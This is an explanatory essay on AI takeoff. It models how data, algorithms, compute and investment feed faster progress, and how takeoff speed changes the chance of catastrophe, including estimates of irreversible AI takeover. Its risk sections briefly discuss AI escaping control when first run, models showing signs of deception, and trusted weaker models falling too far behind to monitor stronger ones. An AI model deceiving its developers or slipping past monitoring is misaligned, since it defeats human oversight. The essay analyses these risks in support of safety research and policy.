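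He suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a small version of that experiment. The experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

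Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe and text together achieved only about 15-fold, so the gains seem to overlap. The largest runs also used millions of times less compute than those at leading companies. Careful filtering probably helps small models more, because they have little room for useless material, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much research on model design also went into making huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that a comparison of small models doesn't measure.

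These results are consistent with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The data experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and Millidge was writing mainly about the three years before his essay.

Ho and colleagues instead collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly "effective data" and "effective model size" had grown. If newer methods learn as much from one billion words as older methods did from two billion, effective data has doubled. Combining the two measures, they found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

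According to Cunningham and colleagues, this work implies that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck. But the method measures the quantity of text and not its quality, so cleaner text raises effective data just as a better learning algorithm does. Ho and Millidge could therefore both be right. Their explanations still have different implications for future progress, because a better algorithm also works on the next batch of text, whereas filtering uses up the gains available from a fixed stock. In a later article for Epoch AI, *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Ho counts better data as part of software progress and calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", probably a misnomer.

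AI researchers might speed up this work a great deal at first. Ryan Greenblatt, who is cited in the data experiment, points out that automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by testing. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep the best selection. Nobody knows how long such gains would last once there was little left on the web to filter. The experiment did not test synthetic text, and most of its sources were selections from the same collection of web pages.

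### Why easily checked tasks gain most

Synthetic data is most useful where a computer can check whether the work is good. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem once in 20 attempts. A lab can run it 1,000 times, test every program automatically and train the next model on the 50 or so that work. If the next model succeeds once in five attempts, another 1,000 attempts yield about 200 correct programs, and the model can start to solve harder problems. The lab needs compute and a reliable test for this, but no new human examples.

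This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise the lab has no successful attempts to select. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning took off partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own.

Testing a business plan or a new drug may take years, and a bad plan can succeed by luck. A lab can pay experts to judge the work instead, but they are slow and expensive. Forethought likewise expects faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or costly.

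Labs build simulated workplaces to make AI's work in more jobs checkable. Millidge sees the effort this takes as a reason to expect longer timelines. He argues that if developers must build environments for every job by hand, models must still lack something central to general learning, and the work will be slow and very expensive. His argument is weaker if AI can build the environments itself, or if skills learned in one environment carry over to many others.

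### Automation that produces its own data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models what happens when such data comes from ordinary economic activity. Firms give a task to AI when that is cheaper than paying people. Each time anyone performs the task, the resulting data improves AI's performance on it, so AI becomes cheaper to use and takes over more tasks. Companies that build self-driving cars already rely on something like this, and some firms have begun to record how their staff work.

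If data from one task helps only with that task, the outcome depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on *η* (eta), which describes the returns to data. AI eventually takes over every task if

$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

With *η* at 0.5, for example, *σ* can be as high as 2. Below that limit, the economy can't easily do without the tasks where AI has little data, so people keep doing them and the data keeps accumulating. Above it, production can shift permanently towards tasks that already have plenty of data, and AI may never take over the rest.

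Automation slows down over time, even when it is complete in the long run. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, a share of 10% in year 10 would drop to 5% by year 20 and 2.5% by year 40. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion require this share to shrink fast enough, so a shortage of data could prevent an explosion.

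If data from one task also helps with related tasks, and chains of these links connect every task to every other, AI eventually takes over all of them, whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. Automation may still be very uneven. Farboodi and colleagues describe a "core" of closely linked tasks whose data mostly improves other core tasks. Little of that data helps with tasks in the rest of the economy, so AI takes those over more slowly. Programming and mathematics could form such a core, since they share many skills.

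If firms reinvest their profits in more capital, the long-run slowdown also disappears and growth becomes explosive in finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data. This result relies on the assumption that data never loses its value. In practice, records of how people used old software or applied an old law become less useful, and firms would have to keep replacing them.

### From capability to money and back

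The link from capability to money is already strong in the AI industry. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the revenue of AI labs has roughly tripled each year, with some outliers such as Anthropic. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Investors still fund most of the labs' spending, so chip purchases depend on what investors expect future models to earn as well as on what current models can do.

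The link is much weaker in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Sales figures leave out part of the benefit, because many people would have to be paid far more than the price of a chatbot to give it up, but AI companies can't spend that extra benefit on chips.

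The condition for self-sustaining acceleration has to include money as well as research. Cunningham and colleagues add three channels, which in the notation of their simpler model come to

$$r\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + r\,s\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C} > 1$$

The first term represents the familiar loop in which more capable AI does better research. In the other two, *ε*<sub>*Y,C*</sub> is the proportional gain in income from one more ECI point. That income pays for training compute *T* and data *D* in the middle term. In the last term it pays for research compute, and *s* is the share of research spending that goes to chips. The formula assumes that purchases rise in proportion to income.

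With the 9% gain in research per ECI point, the research loop has a strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. To bring the total to 1, the economic channels must add the remaining 0.41. This requires each ECI point to raise a lab's income by about 4%, if training compute also has an elasticity of 6.5, chips take two thirds of research spending, and data contributes nothing.

Labs may already meet that condition. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues use, compute and algorithms together add about 17 points a year, so revenue that triples every year grows by 6% or 7% per point. But some of that growth came from customers who only recently adopted existing tools, and from labs expanding their sales staff, rather than from better models. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic channels out of their estimate, partly because they expect these channels to work more slowly than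 the research loop.

### Feedback between sectors

The formula comes from a more general theory that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They treat the economy as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For instance, better chips help researchers find better algorithms, and AI that runs on those algorithms helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector.

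A table of numbers, or matrix, can describe all these links. Each entry gives the percentage increase in one sector's rate of discovery when technology improves by 1% in another sector or the same one. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback, exceeds 1.

This invented example has two sectors, software and chips. The rows show what drives discoveries in software (top) and chips (bottom). The columns show the effects of better software (left) and better chips (right).

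$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.2\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither sector can accelerate on its own, since 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. With the weak links in *M*<sub>1</sub>, a 1% improvement in both technologies raises discoveries in each sector by 0.9%. Discoveries fail to keep up with the technology, and growth slows. With the stronger links in *M*<sub>2</sub>, the same improvement raises discoveries by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. The largest eigenvalues of *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are 0.9 and 1.1, respectively. In this example, AI has become no better at research within either sector, so growth accelerates only because each sector now helps the other more.

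Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, give the calibrated results for a general audience. Growth would become explosive once AI took over 13% of tasks in every sector, including research.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. The AI workforce depends on spending on chips, the quality of the chips and the efficiency of the software. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks, and the return to research is 1 for software and 5 for chips. A 1% larger AI workforce then raises output, and therefore spending on chips, by *f* percent. It also improves software by *f* percent and chips by 5*f* percent. The workforce grows by 7*f* percent in total, which exceeds the original 1% once *f* is above one seventh, or about 14%. The return of 5 is an assumption, but Davidson and colleagues find that past hardware research had much weaker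 diminishing returns than research in other sectors. They estimate that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

Growth would rise well before automation reaches the 13% threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Just above the threshold, the economy might still take many decades to reach a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite. In a much faster case from the working paper, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. A real economy would run into physical limits first, so the result is best read as a sign of very rapid growth within that time.

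Both the 13% and the six years depend on the assumption that *σ* between tasks is exactly 1. With a lower *σ*, the tasks left to people would hold back the economy, as they hold back research in Tadepalli's model. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but show that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. So we can infer little from the threshold about an economy in which AI's share stays at 13%.

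The calibration also relies on historical data. Its returns to software research come partly from Ho and colleagues' estimates, and if much of the progress they measured came from filtering a limited stock of text, future returns could be lower. Chip designers may also find it hard to repeat the gains of the past 60 years as they approach the physical limits of transistors.

### Better chips and an industrial explosion

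If AI could do all the research on chips, the software loop would gain a second source of progress. More efficient chips would run more AI researchers and experiments and allow larger training runs, easing the compute shortages that could end a software-only acceleration. The first gains might come from better chip designs that existing factories could make, but manufacturing and testing even these usually takes many months. New chip factories take years to build. Automating chip research would therefore add little to a software explosion that lasted only a few months, though it could matter a great deal over several years.

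Davidson's 2023 simulation for Open Philanthropy gives a rough estimate of these loops' combined effect. It includes software research, hardware research and rising investment, but leaves out data. With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks takes about 12 years if only people do the work, and about 5 years if AI also helps with research and raises output.

In an industrial explosion, AI and robots would build factories, power stations, mines and more robots. In their review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Today a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If machines can operate and build other machines, output can grow as fast as the stock of machines.

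Suppose $100 of automated machinery produces $50 of goods a year, the owners spend $40 of that on new machinery, and $10 of the old machinery wears out. The stock grows by 30% a year and doubles in about 2.6 years. If researchers then halve the cost of building machines, the same $40 buys twice as many, and the stock grows by 70% a year. In this example, automated production alone produces fast exponential growth, and automated research raises the growth rate.

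The time robots and factories take to build copies of themselves limits how fast an industrial explosion can go. Software can double in efficiency within months and spread to every data centre at once, whereas robots have to dig foundations and install equipment at each site. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to come first and lead to explosive industrial growth. An industrial explosion could also begin without a software explosion, if companies gradually automated physical work and kept reinvesting the output.

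### Power, factories and the size of the economy

If the stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large after three years. If computing power per dollar and per watt doubled every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, companies would by then need about 13 times as much electricity for AI and would spend about 13 times as much each year on chips.

World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If spending on AI chips and data centres started at $1 trillion a year, it would reach $13 trillion after three years and exceed world output before the end of the sixth year. Companies would have to slow their spending growth long before that unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Even if output grew by 30% a year and AI's share of it stayed constant, compute would grow only about 1.8-fold a year. Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues list power, capital and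 economic growth among the likely limits on compute.

Physical shortages could slow growth sooner. A data centre needs advanced processors, fast memory chips and a connection to the electricity grid. When the factories that make processors or memory are running at full capacity, extra money mostly raises prices until new factories open. Local authorities may also refuse permission to build if residents object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, and faster AI research wouldn't speed up these decisions.

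A loop that looks strong for one company can therefore be weak for the industry. A lab whose revenue triples can buy three times as many chips at nearly the going price, partly by outbidding others. But all labs can't do this at once until suppliers produce more chips. Labs can still expand their largest training runs for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. In a simpler version of Davidson's 2023 model, without AI automation, effective compute for the largest run grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

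Because the loop depends on investors, it can also run in reverse. If a new model earned less than investors expected, they might provide less money for chips, and the next model would be a smaller improvement. Investors would then be less willing to fund the model after that, even if the algorithms were still getting better.

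## How the speed of takeoff changes the chance of catastrophe

A short takeoff gives people less time to make each new system safe, but it also exposes them to danger for fewer months. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from.

### Adding up the hazard

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

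$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

At a hazard of 1% a month, the cumulative hazard *H* reaches 0.12 after a year, and the probability of catastrophe *P* is about 11%. *P* is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe in one month leaves no later months at risk.

This difference grows with the hazard. An *H* of 0.69 means a 50% chance of catastrophe, and doubling it to 1.39 raises the chance only to 75%. So a safety measure that halves the hazard cuts a 75% risk to 50%, but a 10% risk to about 5%.

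### Time, steps and learning

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger, both of which safety knowledge reduces. The distinction goes back to Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each gain in capability.

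In the notation of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, slightly simplified, the cumulative hazard is

$$H=\int\left[\frac{h(F)}{v(F)}+k(F)\right]e^{-S}\,dF$$

Here *F* is capability, *v* is how fast it rises, and *S* is the safety knowledge the lab has when it reaches *F*. The state hazard per month is *h*, and the step hazard per unit of capability is *k*. If *S* stayed the same, doubling *v* would halve the first term, because the lab would spend half as long at each level of capability, and would leave *k* unchanged. But the lab also reaches each level with less safety knowledge, which makes both terms larger than they would be if *S* stayed the same.

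A takeoff might pass through ten levels of capability, spending either one month or two at each. If the hazard is 2% a month, the ten-month takeoff has an *H* of 0.2 and an 18% chance of catastrophe. The twenty-month takeoff has an *H* of 0.4 and a 33% chance, so the faster takeoff is safer. A constant monthly hazard would fit a world where the main danger is criminals misusing whatever models are available.

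Now suppose that the cumulative hazard doesn't grow with time but rises by 0.02 at each new level, perhaps because a new model is most likely to escape control when developers first run it. Both takeoffs pass through ten new levels, so *H* is 0.2 for both and speed makes no difference.

Learning from safety research changes this result. If each month of research cuts all later hazard by 10%, the last step of the fast takeoff comes after ten months of research and adds 0.007 to the total hazard instead of 0.02. The last step of the slow takeoff comes after twenty months and adds only 0.002. The chance of catastrophe is then 11% in the fast takeoff and 7% in the slow one.

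| Source of the hazard | Ten-month takeoff | Twenty-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time: 2% a month | 18% | 33% |
| Steps: 0.02 each | 18% | 18% |
| Steps, with safety learning | 11% | 7% |
| Time: 2% a month, with safety learning | 12% | 16% |
| Time: 0.05% a month at first, doubling at each level, with safety learning | 20% | 17% |

The last two rows show that learning doesn't always favour a slow takeoff. If every month is equally dangerous, a slow takeoff is riskier because the extra months add more hazard than the extra research removes. A slow takeoff is safer if most of the danger lies at the highest levels, since the early months then add little hazard and the research done in them protects people later.

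According to Gan, an extra month at a given level lowers the total risk if the research done that month removes more hazard from the rest of the takeoff than the month itself adds. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), points out that the balance depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences. Two people who both want to minimise risk can therefore disagree about speed.

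### The AI Futures Project's example

Few forecasters have published risk estimates for more than one takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for slowing down American AI companies, includes a short worked example. In it, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A "safety-case" regime, in which independent assessors estimate the risk each company is taking and the government caps that risk, reduces the chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

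The regime lowers the cumulative hazard from about 1.39 to 0.51, a reduction of 63%. All these figures are judgments. The AI Futures Project offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

Speed accounts for only part of the drop from 75% to 40%. Under such a regime, a company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a misbehaving model, monitoring its AI researchers more closely or choosing a design that is less efficient but easier to understand. Some of the benefit would remain even if the takeoff still took 18 months.

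The AI Futures Project translates the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. At that rate, the three would reach a cumulative hazard of 0.51 in 17 months. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would have to be about 0.6% to keep the cumulative hazard the same. Even 1% a month is an extraordinary risk to permit. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly risk.

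Gan built a full model around the example. In a full-speed takeoff, the modeled hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A rate of 1.2 held for a whole month would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months because capability rises so fast near the end.

To represent the safety-case regime, Gan adds a year of safety research before the takeoff. This research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36, which lowers the total from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds only 0.02, because the early models are not very dangerous. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the chance of catastrophe would be 40%. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for the AI Futures Project's judgment to hold, but is not independent evidence for it. If safety research achieved nothing, putting less compute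 into capability research would raise the risk in this model, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous systems.

Other forecasters give lower risks, though not for particular takeoff speeds. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gives a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers, which give medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the regime removed the same proportion of the hazard, the risk would fall to about 10%.

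The timing of the extra months also matters. In the last row of the table, the slow takeoff spreads ten extra months evenly over all ten levels. Using all of them at the first level would reduce the risk to about 8% instead of 17%, assuming that research on weak models is as useful as research on strong ones. The AI Futures Project expects research on strong models to be more useful. It would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can do more of the safety work. Nobody has measured how the value of safety research changes with capability, so it is hard to say which assumption is right.

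### Economic growth and extinction

Economists have studied a similar question about technology in general, over centuries instead of months. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world in which the risk of catastrophe at any given time depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If it does become safe, faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels and raises the chance of survival.

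In this model, permanently stopping technological progress makes catastrophe certain eventually, because even a tiny hazard adds up without limit if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a setback that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

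Technology might become safer because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. In the model, *A* is the level of technology, and people consume a share *x* of what it could produce and give up the rest to reduce danger. The yearly hazard is

$$\bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where *α* and *β* are positive and *β* is larger, so people can always lower the hazard by spending the gains from new technology on safety. At first they accept the danger, because extra consumption is worth a lot to them. Later they have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so they cut *x*. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.

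The result depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated one case with *γ* at 1.5, technology growing by 2% a year and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the hazard is higher right after it. People in this simulation eventually sacrifice so much for safety that, by the paper's formulas, consumption ends up growing by 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

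There is some evidence that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of income that people spend on health and to the sharp growth of research on alternative energy. But an AI takeoff may be over before greater wealth has much effect on policy. For wealth to reduce the risk, safety spending must also respond to the danger, and a company racing its rivals may not respond as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ideal planner does.

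They give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose that technology raises the hazard, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster technology can't hurry. Let the yearly hazard be

$$\frac{0.1A}{(1+t)^2}$$

where *t* is time in years. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the hazard falls too slowly and a catastrophe is certain.

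An AI takeoff could resemble this example. Automated researchers might speed up safety research along with other research, but parliaments and courts would probably not work much faster. The paper's main conclusion applies to all technologies speeding up together, and the paper acknowledges that speeding up only some of them could have a different effect.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the argument, also objects that hurrying towards the peak may be a mistake if the hazard is low today but will be very high for a time. The figures above support this objection. At 0.1% a year, the world would need almost 1,400 years to build up the cumulative hazard of the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff. Delaying that takeoff by a year, unlike stopping it forever, would add only 0.001 of background hazard. The delay would lower the total risk if it made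 the takeoff just 0.1% less hazardous. Even if the takeoff had only a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 2% reduction in its hazard would be enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies. They assume that the hazard, or risk per unit of time, is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time an advance takes and multiplies the hazard during that time by 2<sup>*ζ*</sup>. If *ζ* is 1, the two effects cancel. Doubling the speed raises the total risk from the advance by 41% if *ζ* is 1.5, perhaps because hurried staff skip tests, and lowers it by 29% if *ζ* is 0.5.

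A good policy response can make acceleration safer than these numbers suggest, because people spend more on safety when more experiments run at once. With such a response, the break-even value of *ζ* in the paper rises from 1 to 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1). This result applies best to measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, and poorly to protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. According to the paper, its formula exaggerates the benefit.

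According to the abstract of a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM took this as a reason to speed up, and wrote that waiting does not eliminate risk and that risk is instead "outrun". But 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) also quotes a more cautious passage from the paper, which says that if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk and there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go.

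### How much risk is worth taking

Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies many takeoff forecasts, models the risk from AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he assumes that each proportional gain in technology carries the same danger however quickly it comes. In this model, society has to decide how far to advance technology before stopping, but the speed of the advance does not affect the total risk.

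A simple example shows how such a decision works. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it to grow until a year's expected loss equals a year's gain:

$$0.01 \times V = 0.10$$

*V* is the value of life, measured in years of current consumption. It rises as people get richer, and they should stop when *V* reaches 10.

Suppose *V* starts at 6. If *γ* is 1, *V* reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, further consumption loses value much sooner, so people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a risk of extinction of about 4%. If the takeoff were twice as fast, with 20% growth and a 2% yearly risk, they would stop at the same level of wealth in half the time, with the same total risk.

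*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion about *γ*. If *γ* is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. If it is 1 or below, the planner should tolerate much more, and the amount depends more on how much growth AI brings. These results concern how much danger the benefits would justify and don't measure how dangerous AI is.

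### What people could do with more time

The main argument for a slower takeoff is that people would use the time well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research on how models work internally. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that the group's members are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

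Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that more time would help because institutions would have more warning of a problem before they needed a solution. They would also be more likely to have AI systems under human control that could help them understand the situation and respond. Forethought expects the benefit to be largest for dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent once they saw them coming, such as pandemics, and smaller for subtler problems, such as damage to people's values.

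Extra time may also make it easier to control the AI systems. Forethought thinks the most practical defences against an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch, test and help train stronger ones. If capabilities rise quickly, the trusted model may be too far behind to notice what the stronger one is doing. A slower release schedule narrows this gap only if each new model is also a smaller improvement on the last. A company that releases a new model every year instead of every three months, with the same improvement each time, gives its staff longer to study each model but leaves the trusted model just as far behind.

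Warnings are useful only if people act on them. If a company sees signs of deception in its models but expects rivals to continue regardless, it may continue too. Governments could also spend the time arguing. In the formula for cumulative hazard, wasted time increases exposure without improving safety knowledge.

### What could go wrong in the meantime

The Forethought note also includes several of the arguments against a slow takeoff. AI could help people design dangerous viruses before it helps anyone stop them. Rival powers might be especially likely to go to war while each fears that the other will soon have superintelligence. If superintelligent AI would later reduce both dangers, each extra year before it arrives adds risk.

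This argument assumes that the danger ends, or at least falls sharply, once the takeoff is over. Gan makes the same assumption by including no hazard after that point in the model. If superintelligent systems stayed dangerous, a fast takeoff would expose people to them sooner without ending the danger.

More countries and companies could also build advanced AI in the meantime. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article on the case for moving faster, reports that Aschenbrenner fears China might get superintelligence first and that authoritarian control could become permanent. Forethought likewise expects that the later AI research becomes fully automated, the more influence China will have.

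The AI Futures Project replies that faster American AI progress currently helps China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in the United States, and American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. A fast takeoff could therefore give China very powerful AI soon after the United States has it. Slowing down while improving security might even increase the American lead. This reply is weaker if China would make the same discoveries independently, or if security would not improve during the delay.

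Wider access to AI could help a terrorist make a weapon, but it could also help hospitals detect an outbreak and governments make better decisions. Forethought weakly expects wider use to do more good than harm, but offers no measurements to support this.

Much of Forethought's note compares arrival dates for fully automated AI research rather than takeoff speeds. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because whatever makes AI harder to improve should both delay the takeoff and slow it down. A late takeoff could still be fast if a single discovery removed the last obstacle. Companies might also switch to a more dangerous kind of AI before a later takeoff. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than models that learned from scratch by playing strategy games.

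Two people at Forethought estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Their estimates were 29% and 54% higher if AI research was fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. But they gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They said they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

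Even people who favour slowing down disagree about when to do it. Everyone at the AI Futures Project supports strict limits once AI can fully automate coding. Some of them think strict limits would clearly help today, while others expect little or no benefit, partly because they disagree about how soon AI will reach that point. Early limits would delay the start of the takeoff more than they would lengthen the takeoff itself. The group thinks this could be good or bad, depending on which levels of capability carry most of the risk.

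## What more safety research buys

In the worked examples above, each month of safety research cut all later hazard by a fixed percentage. That percentage depends on how much compute and labour a lab gives to safety, and on how quickly researchers can turn those resources into results. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Estimates therefore start from general patterns in research or from forecasters' judgments.

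### Problems of unknown difficulty

Someone who has proofread a hundred pages can estimate how long a thousand will take. But when a research problem has to be solved only once, people may not know even roughly how much work it needs. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a simple model for such problems. His examples include economical fusion power and a concrete description of human values.

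In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a problem has a threshold: spending below it achieves nothing, and spending that reaches it solves the problem. Suppose we know only that the threshold lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, and we consider every doubling within that range equally likely. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

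If a safety problem could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling of the total adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling takes 100 researcher-years and the last takes 50,000. Because these returns are logarithmic, one more researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of success after 1,000 researcher-years as after 10,000.

Those odds apply before anyone starts work. If 10,000 researcher-years have already failed to solve the problem, the easier possibilities are ruled out, and the next doubling has a 30% chance of success. But this figure depends on the assumed upper limit on the problem's difficulty. If the problem might take up to a million researcher-years, the chance is only 15%, and it is lower still if the problem may have no solution.

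A whole field can have logarithmic returns too. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their value. If researchers solve the easier problems first, each doubling of total resources adds roughly as much benefit as the last. Exponential growth in funding then produces only linear progress. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of new drugs in the United States, where approvals have followed a roughly straight line while research spending grew exponentially.

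AI safety may not follow the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt cites a study of scientific fields in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If AI safety still counts as new, its returns may diminish more slowly than the rule implies. One discovery may also matter far more than all the others, in which case progress would come in a single jump and the model for a single problem would fit better.

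### Steps that must follow one another

These models count total effort, regardless of how long the work takes. But during a takeoff, a lab with plenty of researchers may still run out of time.

Suppose a safety project would take one team 20 months. Any number of people could share 12 months of the work, but the other 8 months consist of experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. A lab with twice the staff would finish in 14 months, and one with ten times the staff in about 9. No lab could finish in less than 8 months unless it shortened the experiments.

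Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some harmful behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing a remedy could take many long runs. They worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### How learning grows with compute

Gan's models of takeoff include a formula for how quickly a lab learns about safety:

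$$y(s)=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Here *s* is the share of the lab's compute that goes to safety research, and *y* is the speed of learning relative to the speed at a 5% share. The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff find out by studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so the lab must quadruple its safety share to double that half.

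| Compute for safety research | Speed of learning | Months of research that halve all later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5%, the usual share | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 55%, after adding the 50% normally used for capability research | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Twenty times the usual compute makes learning less than three times as fast, and a lab that gives safety research no compute still learns at half speed. Both results follow from the one half and the square root in the formula, which Gan lists as illustrative parameters. Gan also assumes the 5% share, and for comparison cites an Anthropic figure that safety used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, which would be a smaller share of all its compute.

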